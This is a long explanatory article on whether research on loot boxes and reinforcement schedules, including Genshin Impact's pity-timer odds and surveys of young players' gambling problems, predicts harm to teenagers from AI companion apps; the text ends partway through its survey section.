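# Unpredictable rewards in AI companion apps: does loot-box research on children predict harm?

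## How variable-ratio rewards work, and why companion apps are compared with loot boxes

Loot boxes are video game items with random contents that players buy with real money, or with a currency that real money buys. Companion apps, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a lasting relationship. Researchers have studied for years whether loot boxes harm young players, mostly by looking for links with gambling problems. Critics of companion apps draw on that debate to argue that unpredictable affection from a chatbot affects a teenager the way a random prize does. Some companion apps now also sell random draws.

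Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. A fourteen-year-old girl wants a game character that appears in a small share of the draws the game sells. She buys a draw, gets something she already owns, and buys another. A boy of the same age talks to a chatbot most evenings. Yesterday it sent him a long message about how much it had missed him. Tonight its replies are friendly but flat, and he keeps writing, or keeps checking his phone, in case another message like yesterday's comes. Both teenagers are repeating an action that is rewarded only sometimes, at moments they can't predict. The open question is whether that similarity is enough for research on players like the girl to predict harm to chatbot users like the boy.

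In the Gambling Commission's *Young People and Gambling 2025* (2025), 55% of British 11- to 17-year-olds who had heard of in-game items said they had opened virtual surprise boxes with in-game money. Players can earn some in-game money without paying, so the share who have spent real money on loot boxes is probably lower. Of those who bought boxes, 60% had used money from their own bank account.

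For chatbots, the figure depends heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of American 13- to 17-year-olds have gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% have had casual conversations with one. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Both surveys cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, and some young people don't distinguish between the two. "ChatGPT is my friend," one child commented in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

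### Skinner's schedules

The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied operant conditioning, the process by which the consequences of an action change how often an animal repeats it. His rats could press a bar whenever they liked, and he measured how fast they pressed. A consequence that makes an action more frequent is called a reinforcer. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry rat because the rat presses more when pressing brings food. Likewise, a warm message from a chatbot is a reinforcer only if users write more when they get warm replies.

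At first Skinner either gave his rats a pellet for every press (continuous reinforcement) or stopped giving pellets altogether (extinction). According to Carl Cheney's 1997 foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), he first tried something in between one Saturday afternoon around 1930, when he was running out of the pellets he made himself. He rewarded only the first press after each minute had passed, and was amazed that the rats pressed more. He later spent years with Charles Ferster working out what different rules did, mostly to pigeons. Their book has 921 figures, which draw on more than 70,000 hours of recordings and about a quarter of a billion responses. It has no statistics. Ferster and Skinner judged by eye when a bird's behaviour had settled, which worked because the changes were so large.

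A reinforcement schedule is a rule that determines which responses earn a reward. The four basic schedules differ in whether the requirement is based on the number of responses (ratio) or on time (interval), and in whether it stays the same (fixed) or changes unpredictably around an average (variable).

- **Fixed-ratio:** every tenth response, say, earns a reward. Animals pause after each reward and then respond fast and steadily until the next.
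- **Variable-ratio:** the number of responses varies unpredictably around an average. Animals respond fast, with little pausing.
- **Fixed-interval:** the first response after a set time, say one minute, earns the reward. Animals do little at first and speed up as the minute runs out, which draws a scalloped curve on the recorder.
- **Variable-interval:** the time varies around an average. Animals respond steadily, but more slowly than on a variable-ratio schedule.

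*Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, a textbook figure of Skinner's pigeon data, shows that ratio schedules produce higher response rates than interval schedules, and that variable schedules produce steadier responding than fixed ones.

To test whether birds on ratio schedules pecked faster only because they got more food, or got it at better moments, experimenters yoked pigeons in pairs. In some pairs, one bird worked on a variable-ratio schedule, and food became available to its partner at the times when the first bird earned it. In others, a variable-interval bird led, and its partner had to match the number of pecks the leader had made for each reward. The variable-ratio bird was pecking faster within two sessions in more than three-quarters of the pairs, and a difference had appeared in every pair within four.

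In *Cumulative Record*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner explains why timed and ratio schedules produce different behavior. When a timer makes the reward available, the reward is more likely to be ready the longer the animal pauses. The first response after a pause is therefore especially likely to be rewarded, and the animal learns to pause. On a ratio schedule, where the reward depends on the number of responses, the rewarded response is likely to fall within a short burst, so the animal learns to respond in bursts.

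Variable-ratio and interval schedules also differ in how much extra responses increase the reward rate. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* gives the expected reward rate on a variable-ratio schedule as E(r) = pa, where p is the chance that a response is rewarded and a is the number of responses per unit of time. With p = 0.1, ten responses a minute bring one reward a minute and sixty bring six. On an interval schedule, the reward rate levels off as responses increase. Suppose a reward becomes available an average of one minute after the last one, and the animal responds at random moments. Ten responses a minute then bring about 0.91 rewards a minute, and sixty bring about 0.98, an increase of about 8%.

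Not every unpredictable reward in an app follows a variable-ratio schedule. The girl's draws do, because twice as many draws bring, on average, twice as many prizes. The boy's messages do too, if each one he writes has some chance of bringing a warm reply. But once he puts the phone down and waits for the chatbot to write first, checking more often won't make its message arrive any sooner. He is then on something closer to an interval schedule, which produces slower responding in the laboratory.

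### Variable-ratio and random-ratio

An experimenter can program a variable-ratio schedule from a list of the number of responses required for each reward. If the list is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, in shuffled order, a reward comes after five responses on average, and an animal that has made eight responses without getting food is certain to get some on the ninth.

A random-ratio schedule is a variable-ratio schedule in which every response has the same fixed chance of reward. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* gives the example of a random-ratio 20 schedule, on which each response has a 5% chance of reward. In the notation of *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, a reward probability of q per response means one reward per 1/q responses on average. A random-ratio schedule can have the same average as a schedule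 built from a list, but the experience differs a good deal. With a 20% chance, it also gives one reward per five responses on average. Past misses don't change the chance of reward, so after eight misses the ninth response still has a 20% chance, and about 13% of waits last longer than nine responses (0.8 to the ninth power is 0.134).

*Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* says that gambling runs on random-ratio schedules and that these quickly produce frequent gambling that is hard to suppress. A loot box with fixed odds works the same way, unless the game has a pity timer, a rule that raises the chance of a rare prize after a run of failed draws.

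### Why occasional rewards are hard to give up

When rewards stop, an animal that used to get food for only some of its responses keeps responding longer than one that got food for every response, even though its responses had brought less food on average. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have studied it since the 1940s. *Avian Emotions* calls it "ubiquitous", with examples across many species and training conditions.

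Children show this pattern too. In the experiment behind *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, children learned faster and more strongly when every correct response was rewarded, but they kept responding for longer after the rewards stopped if only some correct responses had been rewarded. To get both fast learning and persistence, the paper suggests rewarding every correct response at first and then thinning the rewards out very gradually.

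*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives the usual explanation, which is that if training included misses, a later run of misses looks like more training, so the subject has trouble telling that rewards have stopped. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a version in which the subject counts the expected rewards that fail to arrive. Because the subject only ever expected a reward with some probability, it takes several unrewarded responses to disconfirm that expectation.

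To calculate how large the difference can be, suppose each response is rewarded with probability p, independently of the others. While the rewards are still running, the chance that the next n responses all go unrewarded is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose also that a user who knows p concludes that the rewards have stopped once this chance falls below 5%.

| Chance of reward per response | Misses before the run is that unlikely | Rewards normally expected in such a run |
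|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3.0 |

If a reward comes every time, one miss is enough to show that it has stopped. If it comes with probability p, suppose the user concludes that it has stopped once the chance of getting that many misses in a row from a working reward falls below 5%. At p = 0.5, four misses have a probability of 6.25% and five about 3.1%, so the user needs five. At p = 0.1 the user needs 29, and for rare prizes the number is roughly 3/p. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and nobody does this calculation while playing a game, but with any other threshold, rarer rewards still take more misses.

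Loot boxes usually keep giving prizes, but a player on a long losing streak has almost no way to tell whether one has stopped. With a 1% chance of a prize per draw, more than a third of players will win nothing in their first hundred draws.

The user at p = 0.1 makes almost six times as many responses before giving up as the user at p = 0.5, but the last column of the table shows that both give up after missing nearly the same number of expected rewards. If animals keep count of something like missed rewards, much of the extra persistence results simply from rewards having been further apart. Some recent evidence supports this. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments in which mice showed no partial reinforcement extinction effect, and notes that earlier demonstrations in mice had not controlled for the rate of reward over time.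 Another study did control for it and concluded that the effect was present, but its two groups of mice were already responding at different levels before extinction began, which makes their decline hard to compare. The mice in these experiments learned that a signal predicted food and did not have to work for it, so the result may not carry over to pressing a bar or buying a draw.

### Prediction error, and Clark and Zack's proposal

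Extinction concerns behavior after rewards end. Researchers have separately studied why unpredictable rewards hold someone's interest while they are still coming. The central idea in this work is reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. In the simplest models, an animal adjusts its expectation after each trial by a fraction of this error. Many neuroscientists think the chemical messenger dopamine carries the error signal in the brain.

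If a reward counts as 1 and a miss as 0, and every response brings a reward, the expectation rises to 1 and the prediction error falls to zero. If only half the responses bring a reward, the expectation settles around 0.5, so each reward is 0.5 better than expected and each miss 0.5 worse, however much practice follows. The average squared error is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a reward. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1, and zero when the reward is certain. The Centre for Gambling Research at the University of British Columbia (UBC) cites a 2003 experiment by Fiorillo and colleagues that is consistent with this pattern. The dopamine response was greatest when the chance of reward was 50%, and also when the size of the reward was most variable. The Centre adds that designers can layer uncertainty, for instance by varying when the reward comes or by offering many different rewards,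 as loot boxes do.

The simple prediction-error model implies that animals will give up sooner after uncertain rewards than after certain ones, but real animals tend to do the opposite. Suppose an animal's expectation moves a fifth of the way towards each outcome, and the animal quits when it drops below 0.05. After certain reward, that takes 14 misses. After p = 0.5 it takes 11, and after p = 0.1 only 4, because the expectation started lower. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* argues more generally that models of this family have never explained the long-standing findings on extinction. It treats extinction as the detection of a change in the reward rate, which is closer to the run-of-misses calculation. Prediction error may well help to explain the appeal of an uncertain reward, but it doesn't explain why people find it hard to stop when the rewards end. Popular accounts of "dopamine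 hits" tend to confuse the two.

In *Engineered highs* (2023), Luke Clark and Martin Zack propose a theory of behavioural addiction based on uncertain rewards. They start from an influential account of drug addiction, in which cues associated with a drug, such as the sight of a syringe, come to grab attention and provoke craving. The drug strengthens this learning each time because it acts directly on dopamine. Slot machines deliver no drug, but Clark and Zack suggest that their variable ratio of wins may have a similar effect, by keeping dopamine signalling going when a predictable reward would let it fade. They argue that the same sources of variability, along with new ones such as infinite scrolling and personalised recommendations, operate in video games, online shopping, social media and pornography.

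In their account, it matters how and when a player finds out what was in the box. Frequency matters too, because a phone lets people do in an hour what used to take an evening. A chatbot conversation seems to fit well on both counts, since the reply comes within seconds and the user can write again at once. Whether the replies vary in a way that users find rewarding is harder to answer and depends on the product.

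The full title of the paper calls variability and frequency "potential prerequisites" of behavioural addiction, meaning that addiction may not occur without them. If Clark and Zack are right, a product whose rewards are predictable and rare should not be addictive. But a product with variable and frequent rewards won't necessarily be addictive. Fishing and reading the news, for example, have variable rewards but aren't usually addictive.

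The direct evidence is suggestive at best. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* describes rats that spent 15 days with uncertain, gambling-like rewards and afterwards reacted more strongly to amphetamine, a drug that acts on the dopamine system, as one would expect if uncertainty alone can sensitise that system. An earlier experiment by Singer and colleagues had found a much larger effect, but its exposure lasted 55 days and the rats had to act to get their reward, and either difference could be the reason. The later paper calls its support for the hypothesis "provisional" and says that these experiments cannot establish whether such schedules are valid models of gambling. The lottery is a counterexample to explanations of gambling based on frequency. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* notes that lottery games are among the most popular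 forms of gambling although the wait between draws is often long, and cites some evidence that the wait helps to keep people playing. This is weaker evidence against frequency as an explanation of why some people can't stop gambling, because a popular game isn't necessarily an addictive one.

### Persistence, harm and beliefs about the odds

The schedule experiments measure how fast an animal responds and how long it continues, not harm. The experiment with children was meant to help parents, so persistence after partial reward was desirable as a way to make good behaviour last. The same effect would be bad for a child who is spending money on draws. Whether persistence is harmful depends on the behaviour and its consequences, which can't be inferred from the schedule alone.

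Persistence overlaps with some symptoms of gambling disorder, such as failed attempts to stop and chasing losses. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes a finding by Horsley and colleagues that frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding after partial reward. Long exposure to gambling might have caused this, or people who are slow to give up might be more likely to become frequent gamblers. A comparison of two existing groups can't show which explanation is right. Horsley and colleagues also called the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling sparse.

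The laboratory results don't quite support the word "habit" either. Psychologists use it for an action that continues even when the animal no longer wants what the action brings. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* discusses the finding that such habits are harder to produce on variable-ratio schedules than on variable-interval ones. On a ratio schedule, an animal's behavior seems to depend more on whether it still wants the reward. If that holds for people, the girl buying draws probably still wants the character, and might stop if she didn't. The boy who checks his phone for a message would be more likely than her to end up checking without wanting anything in particular.

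What people know and believe also matters. Even pigeons used information about the schedule when they had it. In one of Ferster and Skinner's experiments, birds on a fixed-interval schedule could see a "clock" that tracked the time since the last reward. When the experimenters suddenly ran the clock backwards, the birds' pattern of responding also reversed.

People have much more information to act on. A player can read the published odds before spending anything, and if a friend tells her that an event has ended, she can stop without a single miss, whatever her history of rewards. Her beliefs can also keep her playing longer than the odds justify, for example if she thinks a rare character is "due" after twenty failures on a random-ratio schedule. The boy may instead believe that the chatbot is tired of him, or that he said something wrong yesterday and should put it right. If so, he is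 writing to repair a friendship, and the share of his messages that get a warm answer may have little effect on when he stops.

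## How loot boxes and pity timers pay out

Genshin Impact is a free-to-download role-playing game in which players collect a team of heroes. Its publisher, which trades as HoYoverse, has taken in more than $4 billion from it, mainly by selling currency that players spend on random draws. The most detailed official account of such a purchase is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). HoYoverse settled the case, so no court tested the allegations, but the complaint's prices and most of its odds come from the game's own menus. All the prices and odds are as of January 2025.

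### Buying one draw

Suppose the fourteen-year-old girl who wants a rare character plays this game. She buys Genesis Crystals, swaps them one for one for a second currency called Primogems, swaps 160 Primogems for a token, and spends the token on a draw. She can't buy the character, or even a draw, directly with money. If she runs short at any step, the game offers her the exchange she needs and eventually sends her to the shop.

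The smallest bundle in the shop contains 60 crystals and costs $0.99. One draw takes 160 crystals, so she needs three of these bundles, which cost $2.97 and leave her with 20 crystals she can't use yet. Larger bundles are cheaper per draw. Thavamuni, Khalid and Iida (2025), in *Inherent Addiction Mechanisms in Video Games’ Gacha*, put the price of a draw at about $2 for a player who buys the $99.99 bundle, and the U.S. Department of Justice gives a general range of $2 to $3. The leftover crystals may matter as much as the price. Ballou, Gbadamosi and Zendle (2022), in *The hidden intricacy of loot box design*, suggest that in-game currencies hide how much a player has spent and exploit her reluctance to waste a small remainder.

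The hero she wants appears on an "event banner", a screen with a countdown that shows the minutes left. HoYoverse replaces the banners about every three weeks. It generally doesn't announce when a hero will return, and in several cases players have waited a year or more. She can earn free Primogems by playing, but she may not save enough before the countdown ends.

When she spends the token, a shooting star falls across the screen and bursts into a colour that shows her prize's rarity. Gold means five stars, the highest rarity. A silhouette then appears in a halo of light, and the prize flashes into focus while its star rating clinks like coins. She learns the rarity a moment before she learns which hero she has, so each draw has two moments of suspense. For $20 or more, she can buy ten draws at once and watch ten animations in a row.

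### Working out the odds

The game's details menu lists a 0.6% base chance of a five-star hero per draw and a guarantee of at least one in every 90 draws. It also lists a "consolidated" chance of 1.6%, which includes the guarantee. But half the time the five-star hero isn't the one on the banner. A player who gets another hero is certain to get the banner hero the next time she wins a five-star hero, which may take another 90 draws. In the worst case she needs 180 draws, which cost $360 to $540.

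The average takes a little more work. Suppose the chance stays at 0.6% until the 90th draw, which always pays. Everyone makes the first draw, 99.4% of players have to make a second, 0.994² of them a third, and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of draws:

1 + 0.994 + 0.994² + … + 0.994⁸⁹ = (1 − 0.994⁹⁰) / 0.006 ≈ 69.7

One prize in 69.7 draws is 1.43% a draw, which is lower than the game's figure of 1.6%, or one in 62.5. The game's figure can be right only if the chance starts to rise some time before the 90th draw, which the menu doesn't mention. Players who collected their own results have concluded that it jumps to about one in three after the 75th draw. If so, the average is one prize in 62.4 draws, or 1.60% a draw, which matches the game's figure.

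The table shows the share of players who would have a five-star hero after a given number of draws. The last column assumes the players are right about the jump.

| Draws made | Constant 0.6%, no guarantee | Constant 1.6%, no guarantee | Genshin Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| 50 | 26% | 55% | 26% |
| 75 | 36% | 70% | 36% |
| 80 | 38% | 72% | 92% |
| 90 | 42% | 77% | 100% |
| 180 | 66% | 95% | 100% |

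Almost two-thirds of players get no five-star hero in their first 75 draws, which cost $150 to $225. The chance then jumps, and most of those who continue get one within the next five draws. *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2022), an economic analysis of why companies sell goods by lottery, gives a 58% chance of reaching the 90th draw without a five-star hero. That would be correct only if the chance stayed at 0.6% throughout, in which case the average wait would be 69.7 draws, not 62.5. With the jump, only about one player in 500 reaches the 90th draw without one.

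The featured hero takes longer, about 94 draws on average, or roughly $190 to $280. Half of players get it with their first five-star hero and half with their second, so they need an average of 1.5 five-star heroes. At least one player in five would need more than 150 draws, because their first five-star hero is the wrong one and both heroes take more than 75 draws each (0.5 × 0.637² ≈ 0.20).

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that HoYoverse made this hard to work out, although a player could learn most of it from the menus. Advertisements promised a "huge drop-rate boost" for the featured hero. According to the complaint, the boost meant only that the hero was available, and the chance of getting it on an ordinary draw was 0.3%. Fifty draws at that rate give a chance of about 14%. HoYoverse also paid a YouTube star more than $100,000 for two short videos. One drew more than ten million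 views and showed her opening twelve boxes in a row and winning the featured hero. The government alleges that the win was faked through editing, because the game allows at most ten draws at a time and the shooting star before her prize was the wrong colour.

Experimental evidence suggests that this sort of presentation works. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 802 participants in which sellers of lotteries could hide the odds, show buyers only the rare successes, or do both. More than 80% of sellers used these tactics. Buyers came to believe they were much more likely to win, and were willing to pay up to six times the lottery's average payout. The sellers expected this and raised their prices.

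### What a guarantee does to the schedule

With a pity timer, the draws no longer follow a pure random-ratio schedule. The chance of winning rises after enough misses, and in Genshin Impact it eventually reaches 1. Even a simple guarantee, with no rise in the chance beforehand, amounts to a random-ratio schedule and a fixed-ratio schedule running side by side. Any draw can win by luck, the 90th is certain to win after 89 misses, and either kind of win resets the count to zero.

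The guarantee benefits players by capping their worst loss. With a constant 1.6% chance, which gives the same average number of draws, 23% of players would still have nothing after 90 draws and about 5% would have nothing after 180. Thavamuni and colleagues describe the pity timer as a price ceiling for this reason. They also write that it increases the average number of draws a player needs, which is wrong if the base chance stays the same. At a 0.6% chance with no guarantee, a player would need 167 draws on average.

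If a company adds a guarantee but keeps the average at 62.5 draws, it has to lower the odds on early draws. A player who can afford ten draws in Genshin Impact has a 6% chance of a five-star hero, compared with 15% if every draw had a 1.6% chance. The guarantee protects players who make more than 75 draws. A child with $25 of birthday money would be better off with constant odds, as long as she stopped when the money ran out.

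The guarantee also makes it costly to give up late. On a constant chance of 1.6%, a player always has 62.5 draws to go on average, however many she has already made. With the timer, and the jump that players have inferred, the number falls as she misses:

- **No misses yet:** 62 more draws on average.
- **After 50 misses:** 26 more.
- **After 75 misses:** three more.

A girl who has missed 75 times can therefore expect a five-star hero for another $6 to $9. If she quits for good, she loses progress that would cost well over $100 to rebuild. Her misses have improved her chances, so it may be sensible to go on if she still wants the hero. People who keep gambling because of what they have already lost are usually making a mistake, since their losses haven't improved their chances.

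The effect on her depends on whether the count carries over when the banner expires. If it goes back to zero, she has to finish before the countdown ends or lose her progress. If it carries over, she can stop today and keep her progress, but she has a reason to come back for later banners. Thavamuni and colleagues describe players who save up their count to improve their chances later, and warn that the plan can backfire. For example, a draw she makes only to build up the count can win a hero she doesn't want, and she then has to start again.

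The coin flip over which hero she gets works in a similar way. Before she draws her first five-star hero, she is on average 94 draws away from the featured one. If she then gets the wrong hero, the average falls to 62.5, because her next five-star hero is guaranteed to be the featured one. Her prospects are therefore better than when she started, at the point when she is most disappointed and has probably spent the most.

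Much of the purchase's unpredictability remains even with a guarantee. The average squared prediction error, p(1 − p), is about 0.006 for an ordinary draw with a 0.6% chance. It rises to 0.22 when the chance reaches one in three and is highest, at 0.25, for the coin flip. If rewards are gripping because they are uncertain, the last few draws before the guarantee should be the most gripping. This is only a theoretical prediction, and it assumes that the player knows the odds.

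Researchers also worry that players could learn from pity timers to expect a win after a run of losses. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that this belief, a mistake in ordinary gambling, is correct in a game with a pity timer. A player who doesn't understand the timer might carry the belief into a game without one, or into a casino. This is plausible, but the risk should be smaller for players who know the rule applies only to that game. When the paper came out, there was little or no research on how pity timers affect players' thinking.

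### Do guarantees make people buy more?

Economic theory suggests a reason for companies to offer a guarantee even if they don't care about protecting anyone. Gan's model is based on the finding that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. On the paper's illustrative curve, a 0.6% chance gets the weight that a 3.4% chance should get. Someone who weighs chances this way may buy a draw that she would turn down if she took the odds at face value.

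In Gan's model, the most profitable way to sell draws depends on whether the buyer foresees that she will keep buying. A naive buyer always thinks the next draw will be her last, then buys another. The company earns most from her by keeping the odds constant. A sophisticated buyer foresees that she will keep going and gives too much weight to the small chance of an enormous bill, so constant odds put her off. The company earns most from her by offering draws at fixed odds and then, after enough failures, letting her buy the prize outright at a price equal to its full value to her. Games usually hand over the prize after a set number of draws instead, but Gan finds that the two arrangements earn almost the same.

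Gan traces the first pity timer to the game Granblue Fantasy in 2016. Before that, games sold draws at constant odds. If the model is right, the change limited what naive buyers could lose and brought in careful buyers who would otherwise have stayed away. A teenager who keeps buying "one last draw" sounds more like the naive buyer, whom the timer protects, but the model includes no data on age.

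There are few direct tests. *Monetization mechanisms in gacha games* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, reports a randomised experiment with 457 people that varied the price of a draw and the guarantee. Both significantly affected how much people intended to pay, apparently by changing how risky the purchase seemed, and the effects depended on people's beliefs about luck. The abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the effects, so it isn't evidence that guarantees increase spending. Intentions are also a weak guide to what someone will do after 75 misses with a countdown running.

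Chen (2023), in *Purchasing Behavior in Electronic Game with Pity System*, registered an experiment that comes closer to the question. The plan was to give 300 people tokens to spend on lottery tickets and count how many they bought. One group would get a purely random lottery, and another would get the same lottery with a guarantee. But a guarantee also raises the average winnings, so people might buy more tickets just because they are a better deal. To control for this, a third group would get a guarantee with the average winnings held constant. The registry marks the trial as completed but lists no results.

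Gambling machines offer some indirect evidence. Ballou and colleagues suggest that pity timers may work like jackpots that are guaranteed to pay out eventually, which can make players feel close to winning. In the experiment they cite, people bet real money on a simulated slot machine. When the jackpot was 25,000 Australian dollars and players understood that it would pay out after a preset number of bets, they bet about 20% more than average. They also bet about 18% more than average when the jackpot grew with each bet but wasn't guaranteed. Neither arrangement had such an effect when the jackpot was 500 dollars. A guarantee may therefore encourage spending when the prize is large, but so may a jackpot that grows with each bet.

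None of this research measured harm in children, even though many children must come across pity timers. Xiao and colleagues examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China in June 2020. Loot boxes appeared in 91 of them, including 57 of the 63 that Apple rated as suitable for twelve-year-olds. Sixty of the 91 (66%) disclosed a pity timer. The true share may be higher, because companies don't always disclose pity timers. Players of the card game Hearthstone found its timer only by analysing large numbers of their own purchases.

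Nearly all the timers in the Chinese games helped the player. The one exception was a game that capped top prizes at two in any batch of ten draws. At its stated odds of 0.5%, a third prize would turn up in only about one batch in 70,000 without the cap, so the cap almost never affected players. More worryingly, industry patents describe systems that would lower the odds for players whose past purchases suggest they will keep paying. In 2021 it wasn't known whether any game used such a system.

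*Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 2022) surveyed 879 adult players in mainland China, 428 of whom had bought loot boxes in the past year. Among these buyers, 93% already knew about pity timers and 87% thought it appropriate for companies to use them. The survey excluded anyone under 18 and recruited partly through a forum for Arknights, a game that has a pity timer. Buyers may also approve of pity timers because they are comparing a loot box that has a guarantee with the same box without one. Their approval doesn't show whether they would spend more or less if guarantees were removed.

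### How much loot boxes differ

Genshin Impact's draws are one design among many. Ballou and colleagues compared 141 games and listed 32 features that might affect what players do, from the currency to whether other players can watch a box being opened. Their list includes three kinds of pity timer. Some give a prize after a set number of draws, some raise the chance of a prize as misses add up, and some give a separate prize for making draws.

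*Playing to Pay* (Lee, Imteyaz and Savage, 2025) found random draws in 37 of 40 top-grossing mobile games in South Korea in October 2024. In three of the games, players had to collect a complete set of random items to receive the main prize. One of these, Lineage 2M, requires ten different parts, which are worth nothing until the player has all ten.

Complete sets are expensive because new parts become harder to draw as the set fills up. Suppose that each draw gives one of ten parts, all equally likely. The first draw always gives a new part. Once a player has nine, only one draw in ten gives her the part she lacks, so the last part takes ten draws on average, out of about 29 for the whole set. A player with nine parts has therefore paid, on average, only about two-thirds of the cost of the set. In a real game the parts can be much rarer. Twelve of the Korean games used a milder version in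 which each item is useful by itself and a full set brings a bonus. Developers can keep adding items to these sets, so a player who finishes one may soon find it incomplete again.

Loot boxes also differ in whether their prizes are worth anything outside the game. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, players receive locked cases and pay to open them. The cases contain decorated weapons that give no advantage in play but that players can sell to one another. The opening animation also shows near misses, in which the player seems to have almost won a rare item. Another Eden has no near misses and no trading, and its draws give characters that make a player stronger. A teenager who opens cases in Counter-Strike can hope to make money, so she is much closer to ordinary gambling than one who plays Another Eden.

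The timing of the draws can differ just as much. Ballou and colleagues give the example of a box with a 1% chance of a rare item. A player who opens one a day will get the item about every three months, while a player who saves up and opens a hundred in an evening will probably get it that night. Both open the same number of boxes at the same odds, but the second player may come to associate opening boxes with winning.

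Ballou and colleagues had little evidence about which of these features matter, and they describe most of their reasons for including them as speculation. They also warn that the features may change one another's effects, so a pity timer might encourage spending in one game and limit it in another. Researchers have nevertheless often treated loot boxes as a single thing. A fifteen-year-old who spent $30 on tradable weapon cases last month and one who spent $30 on draws towards a guaranteed hero would give the same answer to a survey question about how much they spent on loot boxes.

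## What surveys of young players found

Most studies of loot boxes survey each player only once. Researchers ask how much people spend on loot boxes and whether gambling causes trouble in their lives, then check whether people who spend more also tend to report more gambling problems. Such a link is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that loot boxes cause the problems. People who already gamble too much may be drawn to loot boxes, or something else, such as a taste for risk, may lead people to both. Follow-up studies, which question the same players again later, can better distinguish these explanations.

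The public debate is mostly about children, but most of the people who answered these surveys were adults.

### The first surveys, of adults

Zendle and Cairns (2018) recruited gamers through Reddit for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*. For ethical reasons, they removed 872 people who gave an age under 18. The remaining 7,422 adults reported their monthly spending on loot boxes and filled in the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire. Its nine questions include whether the person has borrowed money or sold something to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counted as problem gambling.

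People without gambling problems reported spending an average of between $1 and $10 a month on loot boxes, while the 104 problem gamblers reported an average of between $20 and $40. Zendle and Cairns measured the strength of the link with eta-squared, which here is the share of the variation in how people's spending ranked that goes with differences between the groups. It was 0.054, or about 5%, for loot boxes and 0.004 for other in-game purchases, where buyers know what they are getting.

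The second figure matters because problem gamblers might simply spend more on everything. If so, the two figures should have been similar.

The recruitment message mentioned loot boxes and gambling, which may have influenced who took part and how they answered. Zendle and Cairns therefore repeated the survey with 1,172 gamers who didn't know its purpose (*Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, 2019). The effect size (eta-squared) was 0.051, almost the same as before.

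### Older teenagers and young adults

Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019), in *Adolescents and loot boxes*, put similar questions to 1,155 Reddit users aged 16 to 18, using a gambling questionnaire designed for adolescents. Those who had paid for a loot box in the past month averaged 4.3 on its 27-point scale, compared with 1.7 for those who hadn't. The correlation between loot-box spending and gambling problems was 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, which here is 12%, more than twice the figure for adults.

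The link between problem gambling and other in-game purchases was also stronger than in adults, at 3.2%. Loot boxes therefore stood out less among teenagers. Their link to problem gambling was almost four times as large as that of other purchases, compared with more than 13 times in the first adult survey. The two surveys used different questionnaires and calculations, so these ratios are rough. Still, teenagers with gambling problems seem to spend more on games in general, as well as on loot boxes.

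The participants volunteered for a loot-box survey on a gaming forum, so they probably weren't typical teenagers. Nearly nine in ten were male, and 181 of the 1,155 (16%) scored as problem gamblers, several times the rate in the broader surveys described below.

Zendle and colleagues also tested whether seven features of loot boxes made the link stronger. Only limited-time prizes and free boxes given away alongside paid ones clearly did, and each explained just an additional 0.7% of the variation in gambling problems. Near misses, resale and in-game currencies also appeared to strengthen the link, but those results were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study did not test pity timers.

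*Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People* (Wardle and Zendle, 2021) had a better sample, with 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 from a British polling company's panel. The invitation didn't mention the subject of the survey. About 12% had bought loot boxes with their own money in the past year. Of these buyers, 16.9% were problem gamblers, compared with 1.8% of non-buyers.

The paper expresses this as an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so the odds of problem gambling were 0.169/0.831, or about 0.20, for buyers and about 0.018 for non-buyers. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 11, and the paper's own figure is 11.4. The ratio fell as Wardle and Zendle took other differences between the groups into account:

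- **Age, sex and ethnicity:** 12.0, slightly higher than before.
- **Impulsiveness as well:** 9.0.
- **Participation in 17 kinds of gambling as well:** 4.4.

Much of the raw link therefore reflects loot-box buyers gambling more in other ways. The last step is a debatable correction, because if loot boxes lead some people to take up gambling, adjusting for gambling also removes part of the effect of loot boxes. The result also depends on the measure of gambling, and other measures gave ratios from 3.2 to 8.8. Only a third of the sample was aged 16 to 18, so this is mainly evidence about young adults.

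*Gaming and gambling behaviours among Italian adolescents* (Mosconi, Bertuccio and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest survey of teenagers, in which 11,965 students aged 15 to 19 at Italian schools completed questionnaires in class in 2023. Almost every eligible student in the participating classes took part, which largely avoids the bias that comes from surveying only volunteers.

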